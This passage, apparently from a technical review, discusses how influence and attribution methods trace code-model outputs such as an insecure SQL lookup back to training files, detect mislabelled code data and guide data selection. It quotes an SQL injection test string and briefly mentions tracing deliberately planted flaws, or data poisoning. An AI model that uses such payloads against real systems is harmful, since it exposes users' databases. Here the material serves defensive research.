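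However, cross-entropy also shrinks the gradient of an operator that the model has memorised. If the model was trained on the web-shop helper 40 times, the gradient of the helper's plus sign may shrink even more than a bracket's. Log-odds might then help on heavily copied code and hurt elsewhere.

Unusual mistakes should be easier to trace than common ones. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015), a study of ten Java projects, found that code with bugs tends to be less predictable than other code, so faulty tokens would keep more of their gradient. But joining strings to build a database command is common, and a model that has learned the pattern well may predict the insecure line confidently, which would leave less gradient to trace.

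### A few lines in a long file

The code that matters is often a tiny part of a file. Chopra found that the median commit (a saved set of changes) adds only 3.2% new text to the files it modifies. He also found that the fix adds at most two substantial lines in 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports and programmers' fixes.

A long file makes it harder for a gradient method to detect those lines. In the earlier calculation, an irrelevant document had an 18% chance of ranking above a 240-token document with four useful tokens. If the same four tokens are in a source file of 2,400 tokens, the chance rises to 39%. Among 80,000 irrelevant files of that length, about 31,000 would rank above the right one. The calculation assumes that the noise in each token's score is independent, which is doubtful for code this repetitive.

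The same problem affects BM25 and encoders. A file of database functions may contain one insecure line among hundreds of safe ones, and an embedding of the whole file would mostly reflect the safe lines. Scoring each function separately and keeping only the highest token scores should both help every family of methods.

Splitting files too finely could remove necessary context, because one function may read the visitor's text and another may put it into the command. CLARC offers some evidence from code search. For functions that call helper functions, Voyage-code-3 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.85 when the text included the helpers and 0.81 when each function stood alone. With neutral names, the scores were 0.59 and 0.31. The helpers seem to matter more when names don't explain what the code does. The comparison isn't exact, since the separated version counts each helper as another correct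 result.

The same few lines can also survive in many different files. Chopra searched the project histories for the SWE-bench fixes and found that the median fix appeared in 18 later versions of the files it had changed, not counting exact copies of the fixed file. An insecure line would presumably survive too until someone noticed it, so near-copies can split the influence of a single line as well as a whole file.

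Short matches are also weak evidence of where code came from. Chopra cites a study by Gabel and Su, which found that code is largely redundant at the scale of one to seven lines. An insecure database call can easily be that short.

### Code that can run

Running code can often settle questions about it, whereas a person or a language model has to judge a similar question about prose, such as whether a passage supports a claim. Venuta and colleagues used this to build datasets for code search. In one, they took 250 programming problems per language, each with 300 solutions that an automatic judge had accepted, and treated all the solutions to a problem as equivalent. In another, they counted a function as a correct result only if it was written for the same problem as the query and passed that problem's tests. Neither dataset relies on human labels like those for BigCloneBench's Type-4 pairs.

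The test has to distinguish the candidates, though. All the functions return 2 for the list [1, 2, 3], so B looks like a match. With [1, 2, 9], B still returns 2 but the others return 4. Ordinary tests would also miss the flaw in the customer lookup, so the test there has to supply a hostile name such as `' OR '1'='1`.

Many training files won't run on their own either. CLARC collected the definitions each function needed to compile and kept only the functions that compiled with standard libraries. A corpus of isolated files would need similar work, and some files would still depend on missing packages or a particular database.

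Compiling source code into machine instructions also removes most of the names a programmer chose, but current encoders perform poorly on the result. On functions that use only standard types, the mean reciprocal rank of Voyage-code-3 fell from 0.87 on source code to 0.29 on assembly, a readable form of machine instructions. The compiled code was also about six times as long as the source.

Tests could make the retraining check more relevant to the company. Engineers could have the model write 200 customer lookups, attack each one with the hostile name, and count how many expose the table. They could then remove or rewrite the top-ranked files, retrain, and repeat the attack. The count would measure the habit rather than the loss on one exact function. If about half of the 200 lookups exposed the table, that share would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, not counting random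 variation between training runs.

Running the training files can't replace this experiment. Function C passes every test that the query passes, but the model might have written the same query without ever seeing C.

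## Can these methods find wrongly labelled examples in code datasets?

Attribution methods find many wrong labels in code datasets when researchers have changed the labels at random. They do less well on real mistakes, and simpler checks often match them. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers, which label programs rather than write them. A label might be which exercise a program solves or whether it contains a security flaw. The models in the main experiments are small and old by current standards, with at most 140 million parameters.

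Suppose the company wants to train a scanner to recognise functions like the insecure lookup. It needs thousands of functions labelled "vulnerable" or "safe", and few are checked by hand. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) describes how the creators of three popular datasets looked for commits that fix a vulnerability and assumed that every function the commit changed had been vulnerable. If a programmer repairs the customer lookup and adds a parameter to it, the five functions that call it need editing too, and all five are wrongly labelled "vulnerable". *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) found errors of this kind. An attribution score should put mislabelled functions at the top of a list, so a person can inspect a few hundred functions instead of tens of thousands.

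### How a wrong label changes the score

Researchers use two scores to find wrongly labelled examples. One is self-influence, an example's effect on its own loss, which tends to be high when the label is wrong. The other is the example's total influence on a *trusted set*, a small collection of examples whose labels are probably right. A wrong label tends to make this second score negative.

Suppose a classifier sorts programs into three classes: sorting, searching and summing. It gives every program a probability of 0.9 for its true class and 0.05 for each of the others. The loss gradient for the classifier's last layer is the activation entering that layer multiplied by a list of errors, one per class. Each error is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. A sorting program with the right label has errors of (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05). If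 someone has labelled it "searching", the errors are (0.9, −0.95, 0.05).

With a plain dot product, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, and the wrong label raises it by a factor of 114. The example's influence on a trusted sorting program with similar activations falls from 0.015 to −0.135, because training on the wrong label makes the model worse at recognising sorting.

Self-influence worked well in an early test on images. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, each to the wrong class to which a model gave the highest probability. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions restricted to the last layer.

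The score fails if the model has memorised the wrong label. Once the classifier gives the wrong label "searching" a probability of 0.9, the mislabelled program's gradient is as short as a correctly labelled program's. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) gives this as a likely reason why TracIn did worse than a rival score on an easy image dataset, though TracIn did better on a harder one. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) adds that self-influence ignores the gradient's direction. A mislabelled example's gradient can oppose those of the clean examples and still be shorter than theirs. Methods that use a trusted set of examples take direction into account, but somebody has to assemble that set.

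### An early test on code

In *Towards Using Data-Influence Methods to Detect Noisy Samples in Source Code Corpora* (2022), Dau, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues tried influence functions and TracIn on POJ-104, a set of 52,000 C programs that solve 104 exercises. They gave a random 10% of the programs in each class a random new label. Then they trained two classifiers: ASTNN, which reads a program's syntax tree, and CodeBERT, which had been pretrained on code and English.

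For the trusted set, they chose validation programs whose labels the classifier predicted correctly and with high confidence. They added up each training program's influence on this set and flagged the programs with the lowest totals. The table shows the percentage of flagged programs that were wrongly labelled. Flagging programs at random would give 10%.

| Classifier | Method | Lowest 1% | Lowest 5% | Lowest 10% |
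|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTNN | Influence functions | 94.2 | 84.9 | 59.7 |
| ASTNN | TracIn | 91.1 | 80.0 | 56.0 |
| CodeBERT | Influence functions | 64.2 | 31.5 | 14.9 |
| CodeBERT | TracIn | 72.4 | 49.3 | 35.4 |

The results are good for ASTNN but much weaker for CodeBERT, the more capable model, especially with influence functions. The 5% of programs that influence functions scored lowest for CodeBERT contained about 16% of all the wrong labels. Extending the list to 10% found essentially no more, whereas adding programs at random would have found another 5% of the wrong labels.

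Dau and colleagues also tested the methods on real data from Devign, a set of C functions from open-source projects, labelled as vulnerable or not. Removing the lowest-scoring 1% of the training functions worked best. When they retrained CodeBERT without them, its accuracy rose from 62.9% to 63.3% with influence functions and to 63.4% with TracIn.

The gain amounts to 11 to 13 more correct answers on Devign's 2,732 test functions, and some of the test labels are probably wrong too. Removing a random 1% lowered accuracy to 61.7%, a surprisingly large fall for so little data, which suggests that accuracy varies between retraining runs by more than the gain. The experiment also doesn't show whether the removed functions had wrong labels.

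### Influence between classes

Several of the same researchers then looked for the source of the noise in these scores (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2023, *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection*). They found that influence between two correctly labelled examples of the same class is almost always positive. Between examples of different classes, it is usually close to zero, and otherwise about equally likely to be positive or negative.

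The three-class example shows how adding up influence over every class can hide a wrong label. The table gives the dot product between a sorting program's errors and those of one trusted program from each class, assuming all activations are equally similar.

| Trusted program | Labelled "sorting" | Labelled "searching" |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 0.015 | −0.135 |
| Searching | −0.0075 | 0.1425 |
| Summing | −0.0075 | −0.0075 |
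| Total | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | −0.0075 | −0.135 |

The wrong label hurts the trusted sorting program but helps the searching one by about as much, so you can't tell the two cases apart from the totals. In a real network, programs of the same class usually have more similar activations, so the total keeps some of the signal. But having many classes adds more noise. In POJ-104, a balanced trusted set contains 103 times as many programs from other classes as from the right one. This may partly explain CodeBERT's poor results, although Dau and colleagues did not test it.

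Nguyen and colleagues correct this by averaging the influence within each class separately and keeping the lowest average. For a mislabelled example, the lowest average normally comes from its true class, so the method doesn't require knowing that class in advance. The correction adds no computing time.

The correction helped most when the trusted set itself contained errors. When pairs of English sentences were ranked by plain dot product, 34% of the worst-scoring fifth had wrong labels, compared with 64% for the class-based version. Varying the size of the trusted set from 10 to 1,000 examples per class made no consistent difference, which is encouraging if people have to check the labels by hand.

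Nguyen and colleagues tested the methods on code by using CodeBERT to judge whether two pieces of code from BigCloneBench do the same job, with 20% of the labels changed at random. They report that, as on English text, the correction improved influence functions, TracIn and the dot product, but not cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length, a useful sign of a wrong label. BigCloneBench also had many wrong labels before any were changed, and a test that looks only for the changed labels would count finding one of these as a mistake.

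### Small models, pretrained models and a simple baseline

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Label Learning for Program Understanding*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared TracIn with methods that don't measure influence. They started with Java250, which contains 75,000 Java programs in 250 classes and has almost no wrong labels. They changed labels either to a random class or always to the next class in the list, which imitates a systematic confusion between two classes.

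Pretrained models lost little accuracy when label errors were random. With half of the training labels wrong, CodeBERT's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 96.1%, while the accuracy of an LSTM, a small network trained from scratch, fell from 93.0% to 56.6%. Systematic errors reduced accuracy more. CodeBERT's accuracy was 85.6% when 40% of labels were moved to the next class.

Wang and colleagues used TracIn to rank the programs by self-influence. They compared it with other methods, including *confident learning*, which uses the classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate how often each class is mistaken for each of the others. They also included a simple baseline that flags every program whose label differs from the classifier's prediction. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for CodeBERT. F1 combines the share of flagged labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that are flagged.

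| Labels changed | TracIn | Confident learning | Prediction differs from label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, random | 80.5 | 97.3 | 93.9 |
| 50%, random | 98.4 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| 10%, next class | 84.9 | 96.9 | 93.7 |
| 40%, next class | 94.4 | 90.8 | 88.4 |

Wang and colleagues helped TracIn by supplying the number of wrong labels, but the baseline still performed clearly better at low error rates.

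TracIn did best when many labels were systematically wrong. Retraining CodeBERT without the programs TracIn flagged raised accuracy from 85.6% to 97.1%, compared with 91.8% for the baseline. The baseline presumably did worse because the classifier had learned some of the wrong labels by the end of training, so its predictions agreed with them. With random errors, retraining CodeBERT raised accuracy by about one percentage point at most, because the errors had lowered it so little.

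### Real mistakes

The results were worse on real errors. Wang and colleagues used 60 training functions that the Devign dataset labels as vulnerable and that other researchers had checked by hand. The published percentages imply that 11 of the labels were wrong. TracIn flagged 12 functions, and 12 chosen at random would include about two of the errors.

| Classifier | TracIn | Confident learning | Prediction differs from label |
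|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 4 of 12 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 13 |
| CodeBERT | 6 of 12 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 13 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 8 of 12 | 7 of 8 | 9 of 12 |
| UnixCoder | 8 of 12 | 9 of 13 | 10 of 15 |

The baseline found more errors than TracIn with every classifier. The differences are only one to three functions, so they are weak evidence about which method is best. But all three methods did worse than they had on most of the artificial errors.

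The last test is the closest to code generation, although the models wrote short English summaries of Java methods. A training example was wrongly labelled if its summary didn't describe its code. Six researchers scored 100 summaries from 0 to 2. For both models, summaries with higher scores tended to have a lower loss. TracIn's self-influence had no significant correlation with the scores, so the loss was the better detector of wrong labels.

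Loss and self-influence both failed to identify one bad example, a method that adds a search condition to a list but has a summary about a database table. Raters gave the summary 0, yet both its loss and its self-influence were among the lowest fifth of the 100 examples. Wang and colleagues think the model had learned to produce this wording because it occurred so often in the training data.

### Later work on code labels

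Later researchers have mostly used other ways of finding wrong labels in code, partly because real mistakes follow patterns. If a dataset labels thousands of harmless callers as vulnerable, the examples reinforce one another, and a classifier may learn that such functions are vulnerable. Each mislabelled example would then have low self-influence.

Methods that rely on predictions also have trouble. Gong and Massacci (2025), in *When in Doubt Throw It Out*, point out that vulnerability detectors are usually so inaccurate that confident learning would flag most of a dataset as mislabelled. The predictions of Dau and colleagues' CodeBERT classifier differed from 37% of Devign's test labels, and most of those differences could have been the classifier's mistakes.

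Other projects examine the code itself. *CleanVul* (2024) uses a language model and rules to separate the changes that fix a vulnerability from unrelated ones in the same commit. About 91% of the labels in its dataset of 11,632 functions are correct. *VulValidate* (2026) has language-model agents rebuild the program as it was before and after the fix, then search for an input that triggers the flaw in the old version. In the customer lookup example, that input would be the hostile name. The five callers would behave the same before and after the fix, which would be good evidence that their labels are wrong. Reviewers who examined a sample of *VulValidate*'s decisions agreed with at least 92.6% of its label corrections.

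*MANTRA* (2025) extends work on noisy labels to larger language models and text generation tasks, and describes earlier work on code as mostly limited to classification. It reduces the effect of bad examples during training rather than tracing an output back to them.

### Why success here doesn't carry over to generation

The insecure lookup reflects a common habit, unlike labels changed at random, which are isolated errors. The files behind it would therefore probably have low self-influence, like the repeated database summary. Recent tests on language models still rely on artificial errors. For example, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) fine-tunes a model on 5,000 examples after corrupting the answers in 500 of them.

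The class-based correction also depends on a classifier having a short list of possible labels. A model that writes code chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step, and several choices may be acceptable. A whole function has no obvious "true class". An insecure file isn't mislabelled in this sense, since it accurately records what a programmer wrote.

Good detection may not require attribution. In the three-class example, the loss is 0.1 for the correct label and 3.0 for the wrong one, so sorting by loss would find the error without computing a gradient. On code, loss did better than self-influence in the summary test, and comparing predictions with labels did about as well or better in most of the other tests. Zhu and Cangelosi consider self-influence better grounded in theory than loss, however.

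The trusted-set score is closer to what the company needs, because it measures influence on chosen examples. The company could use 50 safe customer lookups as queries and look for training files with strongly negative scores. But none of these experiments tested whether the methods can find the files that taught a model one insecure way to build a string, which is much harder than finding a program filed under the wrong exercise.

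## Do gradient scores identify the data that teaches a model to write code?

Gradient scores can suggest which kinds of examples help a model write code, but the published experiments don't show that the scores can identify the individual files that led the model to write a particular function. Most of these experiments test what makes a model better at solving problems, whereas the company wants to know what taught its assistant one bad habit.

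### Code in the pretraining data

Grosse and colleagues traced queries back to pretraining data, including requests to write code. Many of the queries came from conversations with an AI assistant larger than any of the four models they analysed. Influence patterns changed a lot with model size, so the researchers weren't sure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail about code, although its queries are about maths and facts. The study used two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and simple equations. Ruis and colleagues then used EK-FAC to score 5 million pretraining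 documents of 512 tokens each, sampled evenly from the whole training run. They took the answers from fine-tuned versions of the models but ignored the fine-tuning data.

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one slope question tended to influence its answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Most factual questions showed no such overlap. Documents that explain how to calculate a slope, in code or in formulas, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Seven of these documents were programs, including a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line. The top 500 documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, but for only 7.4% of reasoning questions with the smaller model and none with the larger one.

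Single documents also usually had less influence on answers to reasoning questions than on answers to factual ones, after adjusting for the answers' length and predictability. If writing code is like doing maths in this respect, the insecure lookup would depend on many files that build strings the same way, each with a small score. This is a conjecture, because none of the questions asked for a program.

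Ruis and colleagues also found that, for reasoning questions, pages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow, were at least ten times as common near the top of the influence rankings as in the training data. Other sources of code were about twice as common near the top as in the training data. The researchers take this as evidence that code is important for mathematical reasoning.

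However, code was just as over-represented at the bottom of the rankings, among the documents that made the answers less likely. It was also over-represented for control questions that need no reasoning, such as one that gives the slope of a line as −22 and then asks for the slope. A small difference in the spread of the scores could produce this pattern. Suppose the scores of prose and code both follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the curve for code is 5% wider. A code document would then be twice as likely as a prose document to score in the top 1 in 10,000, and also in the bottom 1 in 10,000, even though code would have no effect on average.

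The study's retraining checks support EK-FAC but don't involve code. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, removed 2,000 of them, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. They repeated each test five times. Accuracy averaged 57% after random removals, 43% after removing the examples with the highest gradient dot products, and 38% after removing those that EK-FAC ranked highest. On a multiple-choice dataset, removing 2,500 of 10,000 examples gave accuracies of 81%, 79% and 74%, in the same order. They did not retrain a model on altered pretraining data, which would have taken far more computation.

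### Scoring examples against correct answers

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to fine-tuning data for both subjects. Their method, Infra, starts from a set of problems that the model has answered correctly and asks which training examples made those answers more likely. With 100 correct answers, the score of a training example $z$ is

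$$\text{score}(z) = \Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} g_{q_i}\Big)^{\!\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

where $g_{q_i}$ is the gradient of the loss on the $i$-th correct answer, and EK-FAC supplies the inverse curvature. Averaging the query gradients turns a question about one output into a question about an ability. The company could do the same with 100 insecure lookups that use different names and tables, so that the score would depend less on the wording of any one of them.

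Infra also scores parts of an example. To score a sentence, the software deletes it and measures how much the example's total score changes. To score a token, it replaces $g_z$ with the gradient of that token's loss. A token's score covers only what the model learns from predicting that token, not the token's role as context for later ones. In the insecure lookup, for instance, a later plus sign attaches the parameter `name` from the first line to the command, but the parameter's token score would not include this. A sentence's score does include such effects, because deleting the sentence changes the context for everything after it.

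Kou and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 100,000 maths questions from MetaMathQA and 75,000 synthetic programming tasks from OSS-Instruct, all with short answers. They took the queries from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python problems. In the second, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Bespoke-Stratos-17k, which contains 17,000 maths and code problems with long worked answers by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. They took these queries from harder benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, which has 400 coding problems, and AIME, an American school maths competition.

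### Hard maths and easy code

Examples from the same subject scored highest in both experiments, but examples from the other subject also contributed. For the Python problems in MBPP, Python training examples had the highest average influence. The most influential maths examples contained an unknown such as $x$ or used formal notation. Problems from the two hardest levels of MATH, one of the sources of MetaMathQA, had more influence than easier ones on both GSM8K and MBPP.

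In the second experiment, hard maths and coding problems had the most influence on maths answers, but easy coding problems had the most influence on code answers. Kou and colleagues suggest that programming depends on learning structure and syntax, which easy problems show more clearly, and that hard maths problems supply the logic.

The choice of queries is another possible explanation. Infra uses only problems the model has solved as queries, and the fine-tuned model solved about 135 of LiveCodeBench's 400. Those were presumably the easier ones, so easy training problems may score highly because they resemble the queries. Training on easy problems would then make the model more certain of solutions it already finds, without necessarily helping it solve more problems. A fairer test would also include correct solutions, written by people or a stronger model, to the problems the model failed.

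Kou and colleagues also analyse only examples with positive scores. This could be misleading, because a category with many helpful examples may have just as many harmful ones. Code, for example, is common at both ends of the rankings for maths questions.

They took the 100 most influential examples for each subject and highlighted the top-scoring 5% of tokens. In maths answers, these were often words that connect steps of an argument, such as "However" and "Therefore". In code answers, they were mostly headings, the marks that open a block of code, and syntax such as the first line of a function. Openings such as "Okay, so I" also scored highly.

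The token scores may partly measure format. Infra computes the likelihood of the whole answer, so a training example can score highly by teaching the model to format its answers like the queries. Code answers also contain more code blocks and function definitions than maths answers, and the comparison doesn't adjust for how common each kind of token is. For the insecure lookup, restricting the query loss to the tokens that join the strings would again help.

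The main sentence-level finding is about *exploration*, where a worked answer reaches a correct result and then tries another approach. Deleting exploration from one sample answer lowered that answer's influence on both maths and code, although some researchers regard exploration as wasted effort. Kou and colleagues then had GPT-4o cut exploration from the whole training set and retrained the model. Its score fell from 77.2% to 73.8% on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, and from 33.8% to 32.0% on LiveCodeBench, where the drop amounts to seven problems. Cutting exploration also makes the training answers shorter, so without a control that cuts the same amount of other text, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from losing exploration and how much from the shorter answers.

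### Retraining on a different mix

Kou and colleagues tested the difficulty result by replacing easy maths problems in the training data with harder ones, and hard coding problems with easier ones, while keeping the total at 17,000. The new problems came from a larger dataset built in the same way. As a control, they also made the opposite change. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

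| Model and training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original mix | 10.0 | 6.7 | 77.2 | 33.8 |
| 7B, harder maths and easier code | 20.0 | 16.7 | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| 7B, easier maths and harder code | 13.0 | 10.0 | 76.4 | 30.0 |
| 14B, original mix | 20.0 | 13.3 | 84.4 | 45.3 |
| 14B, harder maths and easier code | 23.0 | 23.3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| 14B, easier maths and harder code | 20.0 | 23.3 | 83.0 | 43.8 |

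The recommended mix raised the smaller model's LiveCodeBench score by 1.5 points, or six problems out of 400, and the larger model's score by one problem. If we treat the results on each problem as independent, the difference between two models near the smaller model's level has a standard error of about 3.3 points. Testing both models on the same problems makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but chance differences between training runs make it less precise.

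The doubling on AIME 2024 is weak evidence, because each year's AIME has only 30 problems and the smaller model went from three correct answers to six. Over 2024 and 2025 combined, it went from five to eleven, which is better evidence but still leaves a lot of room for luck. The control casts more doubt on the result, because for the larger model, the opposite change in difficulty raised the AIME 2025 score by as much as the recommended one. Over both years, the larger model solved 10 problems with the original mix, 14 with the recommended mix and 13 with its opposite.

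The comparison between the two new mixes is more favourable to the difficulty rule. On LiveCodeBench, the recommended mix beat its opposite by 21 problems with the smaller model and seven with the larger one. But the mixes differ in both maths and code, so the harder maths alone might have caused the difference, without any help from the easier coding problems. Separating the two effects would take two more training sets, one that changes only the maths and one that changes only the code.

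Kou and colleagues report one result for each model and dataset, with no sign of repeated training runs. They also have no control that swaps in new problems at random, so they can't tell whether new problems help regardless of difficulty, which could explain why both mixes raised the AIME scores. The influence scores and the final results came from the same benchmarks, so the choice of rule depended partly on the test problems. A rule as coarse as "harder maths, easier code" can't reflect much about individual test problems, but fresh benchmarks would still have been a better test.

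Even a large, repeatable gain would support only the rule of replacing easy maths problems with hard ones. That rule can be applied without influence scores, and earlier work had already recommended hard maths problems on other grounds. To test the ranking of individual examples, researchers would have to compare high-scoring and low-scoring examples of the same subject and difficulty.

The ranking of single examples also appears unstable. Kou and colleagues recomputed the code scores for the Llama model with fewer correct answers and compared the new rankings with the one from 100 answers. The correlation was 0.51 with ten answers, 0.62 with 25 and 0.60 with 50. They describe the estimates as robust, which seems reasonable for averages over thousands of examples, but a correlation of 0.60 would leave many individual files in quite different positions.

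### Choosing examples for a data generator

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SCoder*, used gradient similarity to choose individual examples to help build a small model that could write good training data for other code models. Given a piece of open-source code, this *synthesizer* makes up a programming problem and its solution.

They first trained the synthesizer on 10,000 examples written by GPT-4o. It then improved on its own output over two rounds. In each round, several saved versions of the synthesizer wrote candidate examples, another model scored the candidates for quality, and a gradient method chose which ones to use for further training. The gradient score of a candidate $d$ was

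$$\text{score}(d) = \cos\Big(Pg_d,\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P g_{d_i}\Big)$$

where $d_1,\dots,d_N$ are the GPT-4o examples and $P$ is a random projection. The gradients came from a separate reference model trained with LoRA. The score resembles the one in LESS, but the target is the average gradient of GPT-4o's examples rather than of examples from a particular task. Zhang and colleagues chose this target because many programming tasks have no good benchmark, and they expected data from a strong model to be useful for most of them.

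Finally, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, first on a common public dataset and then on 60,000 examples from the improved synthesizer. To measure how much the gradient step contributed, they repeated the process without it. The table gives the percentage of problems the final model solved when the synthesizer had 7 billion parameters and when it had 14 billion.

| Benchmark | 7B, all steps | 7B, no gradient step | 14B, all steps | 14B, no gradient step |
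|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 78.7 | 75.1 | 80.5 | 76.1 |
| MBPP | 79.1 | 74.4 | 81.0 | 74.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 21.4 | 18.2 | 22.2 | 20.0 |
| BigCodeBench | 47.4 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 44.8 |

The score fell in all eight comparisons, by 2.2 to 6.1 points. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so each fall there amounts to six or seven problems, but luck with particular test problems is unlikely to explain consistent falls across benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the gradient step with random selection, and with selection by how predictable a model found each example. Both did worse than the gradient step. The difficulty experiment had no such baseline.

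The effect is puzzlingly large, though. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned the same code model on 40,000 synthetic examples, using the synthesizers before and after the two rounds of improvement. With synthesizers of these sizes, the rounds raised the four benchmark scores by only 0.3 to 3.3 points. Leaving out the gradient step therefore lowered the scores by more than the whole process, including that step, had raised them. The final models had different training data in the two experiments, so the numbers needn't match. A synthesizer may also get worse when it trains on its own output without careful selection. Repeated runs would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

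These results support gradient similarity as a filter for synthetic code. They give less evidence about attribution, because the chosen examples trained the synthesizer and affected the final model only through the synthesizer's output. The comparison with random selection also doesn't show that gradients were necessary, because selection with an encoder might have produced equally good examples.

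### Deleting low-quality code

In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of a group of examples directly, without attribution scores. They collected 4.4 million Python functions and their descriptions from The Stack, a public code dataset, and checked the functions with Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns associated with known problems. They used 686 rules, 582 of them about security. Semgrep flagged 219,723 functions, or 4.98%. SQL injection, the flaw in the customer lookup, was among the five most common security problems.

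They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on the full dataset. Then they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on a cleaned dataset, which left out the flagged functions and another 37,253 with syntax errors. Both fine-tuned models wrote functions for the same 551,641 descriptions, none of which came from the training data.

Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions written by the first model and 2.16% of those written by the second. In one example, the first model used MD5, a method of scrambling data that is no longer secure, while the second used SHA-256. The cleaning did not noticeably affect whether the code worked. The models solved 51% and 50% of the problems in HumanEval, a difference of one or two problems.

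One flagged function can contain several issues. The number of issues fell by 69%, but unevenly. The table below gives approximate counts, calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| Type of issue | Full training data | Cleaned training data | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability | 47,900 | 13,800 | 71% |
| Best practice | 18,400 | 4,600 | 75% |
| Security | 5,000 | 2,800 | 45% |
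| Correctness | 1,900 | 1,300 | 32% |

Security problems, which matter most to the company, were harder to remove than untidy code. Pretraining is a likely reason. Before fine-tuning, the model produced about 5,100 security issues for the same descriptions, and Improta and colleagues had no access to its pretraining data. Cleaning only the fine-tuning data seems to have weakened, but not removed, the model's existing tendency to write insecure code.

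The experiment has some of the same gaps as the others. Improta and colleagues trained one model on each dataset and did not test removing an equal number of functions at random. But each model produced more than half a million outputs, so chance variation between outputs is negligible, and it seems unlikely that deleting a random 6% of the data would cut the rate of flagged functions by more than half. A more serious concern is that the researchers used Semgrep both to choose the functions to delete and to judge the results, so the second model may still write some of the same flaws in forms that Semgrep doesn't detect. Two researchers checked 400 of its warnings by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and found 97.75% of them correct, but that check can't reveal the flaws Semgrep missed.

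Testing the flagged functions one at a time would not have worked, because if the fall were divided equally among them, each would account for only about 0.00002 percentage points. For the insecure lookup, the company could likewise use a code scanner to find every file that builds database commands from strings, delete or rewrite those files as a group, and measure the result without calculating a gradient.

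However, a scanner finds only code that displays the flaw. It would miss a script that builds file paths and log messages by joining strings, even if that script had strengthened the model's habit of doing so. Gradient scores could in principle find such files, and this dataset would be a good place to test them. Researchers could rank the 4.4 million functions by their influence on a sample of insecure outputs, delete as many of the top-ranked functions as Semgrep flagged, and retrain the model several times. If this reduced security issues by more than the 45% that Semgrep's deletions achieved, the ranking would have found influential code that a scanner can't recognise.

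## Can a generated snippet be traced to the training code it came from?

In tests, search tools usually find the file a snippet came from if the snippet is at least 60 tokens long and the file is in a collection they can search. But a matching file doesn't prove that a model learned the code from it, and most of these tests don't check whether it did.

Several people might want to trace the insecure lookup. The web shop's author may want credit. The developer who asked for the function may need to know its licence, because many open-source licences require anyone who reuses the code to keep the author's notice. The company wants to find the flawed file. If someone planted the flaw, tracing it could also expose an unreliable data supplier or a breached server, as *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) points out.

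Some assistants already show links to possible sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* cites a study by Bifolco and colleagues in which up to 48% of the links from Google's Gemini were unrelated to the code.

### How often models reproduce training code

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) measured reproduction with pairs of models. The target model had trained on a set of functions. The reference model was an earlier version that had not yet reached that part of the training data, though it had sometimes already seen the same code. Each model received the first line of a function and the code just before it, up to 250 tokens, and wrote the rest of the function. Most datasets supplied 5,000 functions, which a language model had selected because they contained logic that an author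 might want to protect.

In one set of Python functions, the target model wrote a near-copy of the original 1.6% of the time, and the reference model did so 1.2% of the time. For only 0.5% of the functions did the target model write a near-copy when the reference model did not. That share ranged from 0.3% to 1.0% across all the models and datasets. The reference model probably wrote near-copies because it had seen almost identical code elsewhere or could predict routine code from its context.

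A model can also reproduce what a function does without copying its text. To detect this, Meeus and colleagues had a coding agent run each original function and the model's version on about ten inputs, and counted a match if the two behaved identically on at least 80% of them. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions matched in behaviour but not in text for the target model and did not match for the reference model. One original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model's version had a completely different structure but gave the same results for 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version never gave the same results.

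A search for similar text would miss most of these cases. For the largest model, 92% of the functions that matched in behaviour were not near-copies. 67% of the near-copies did not behave like the original, often because they shared only routine code or comments.

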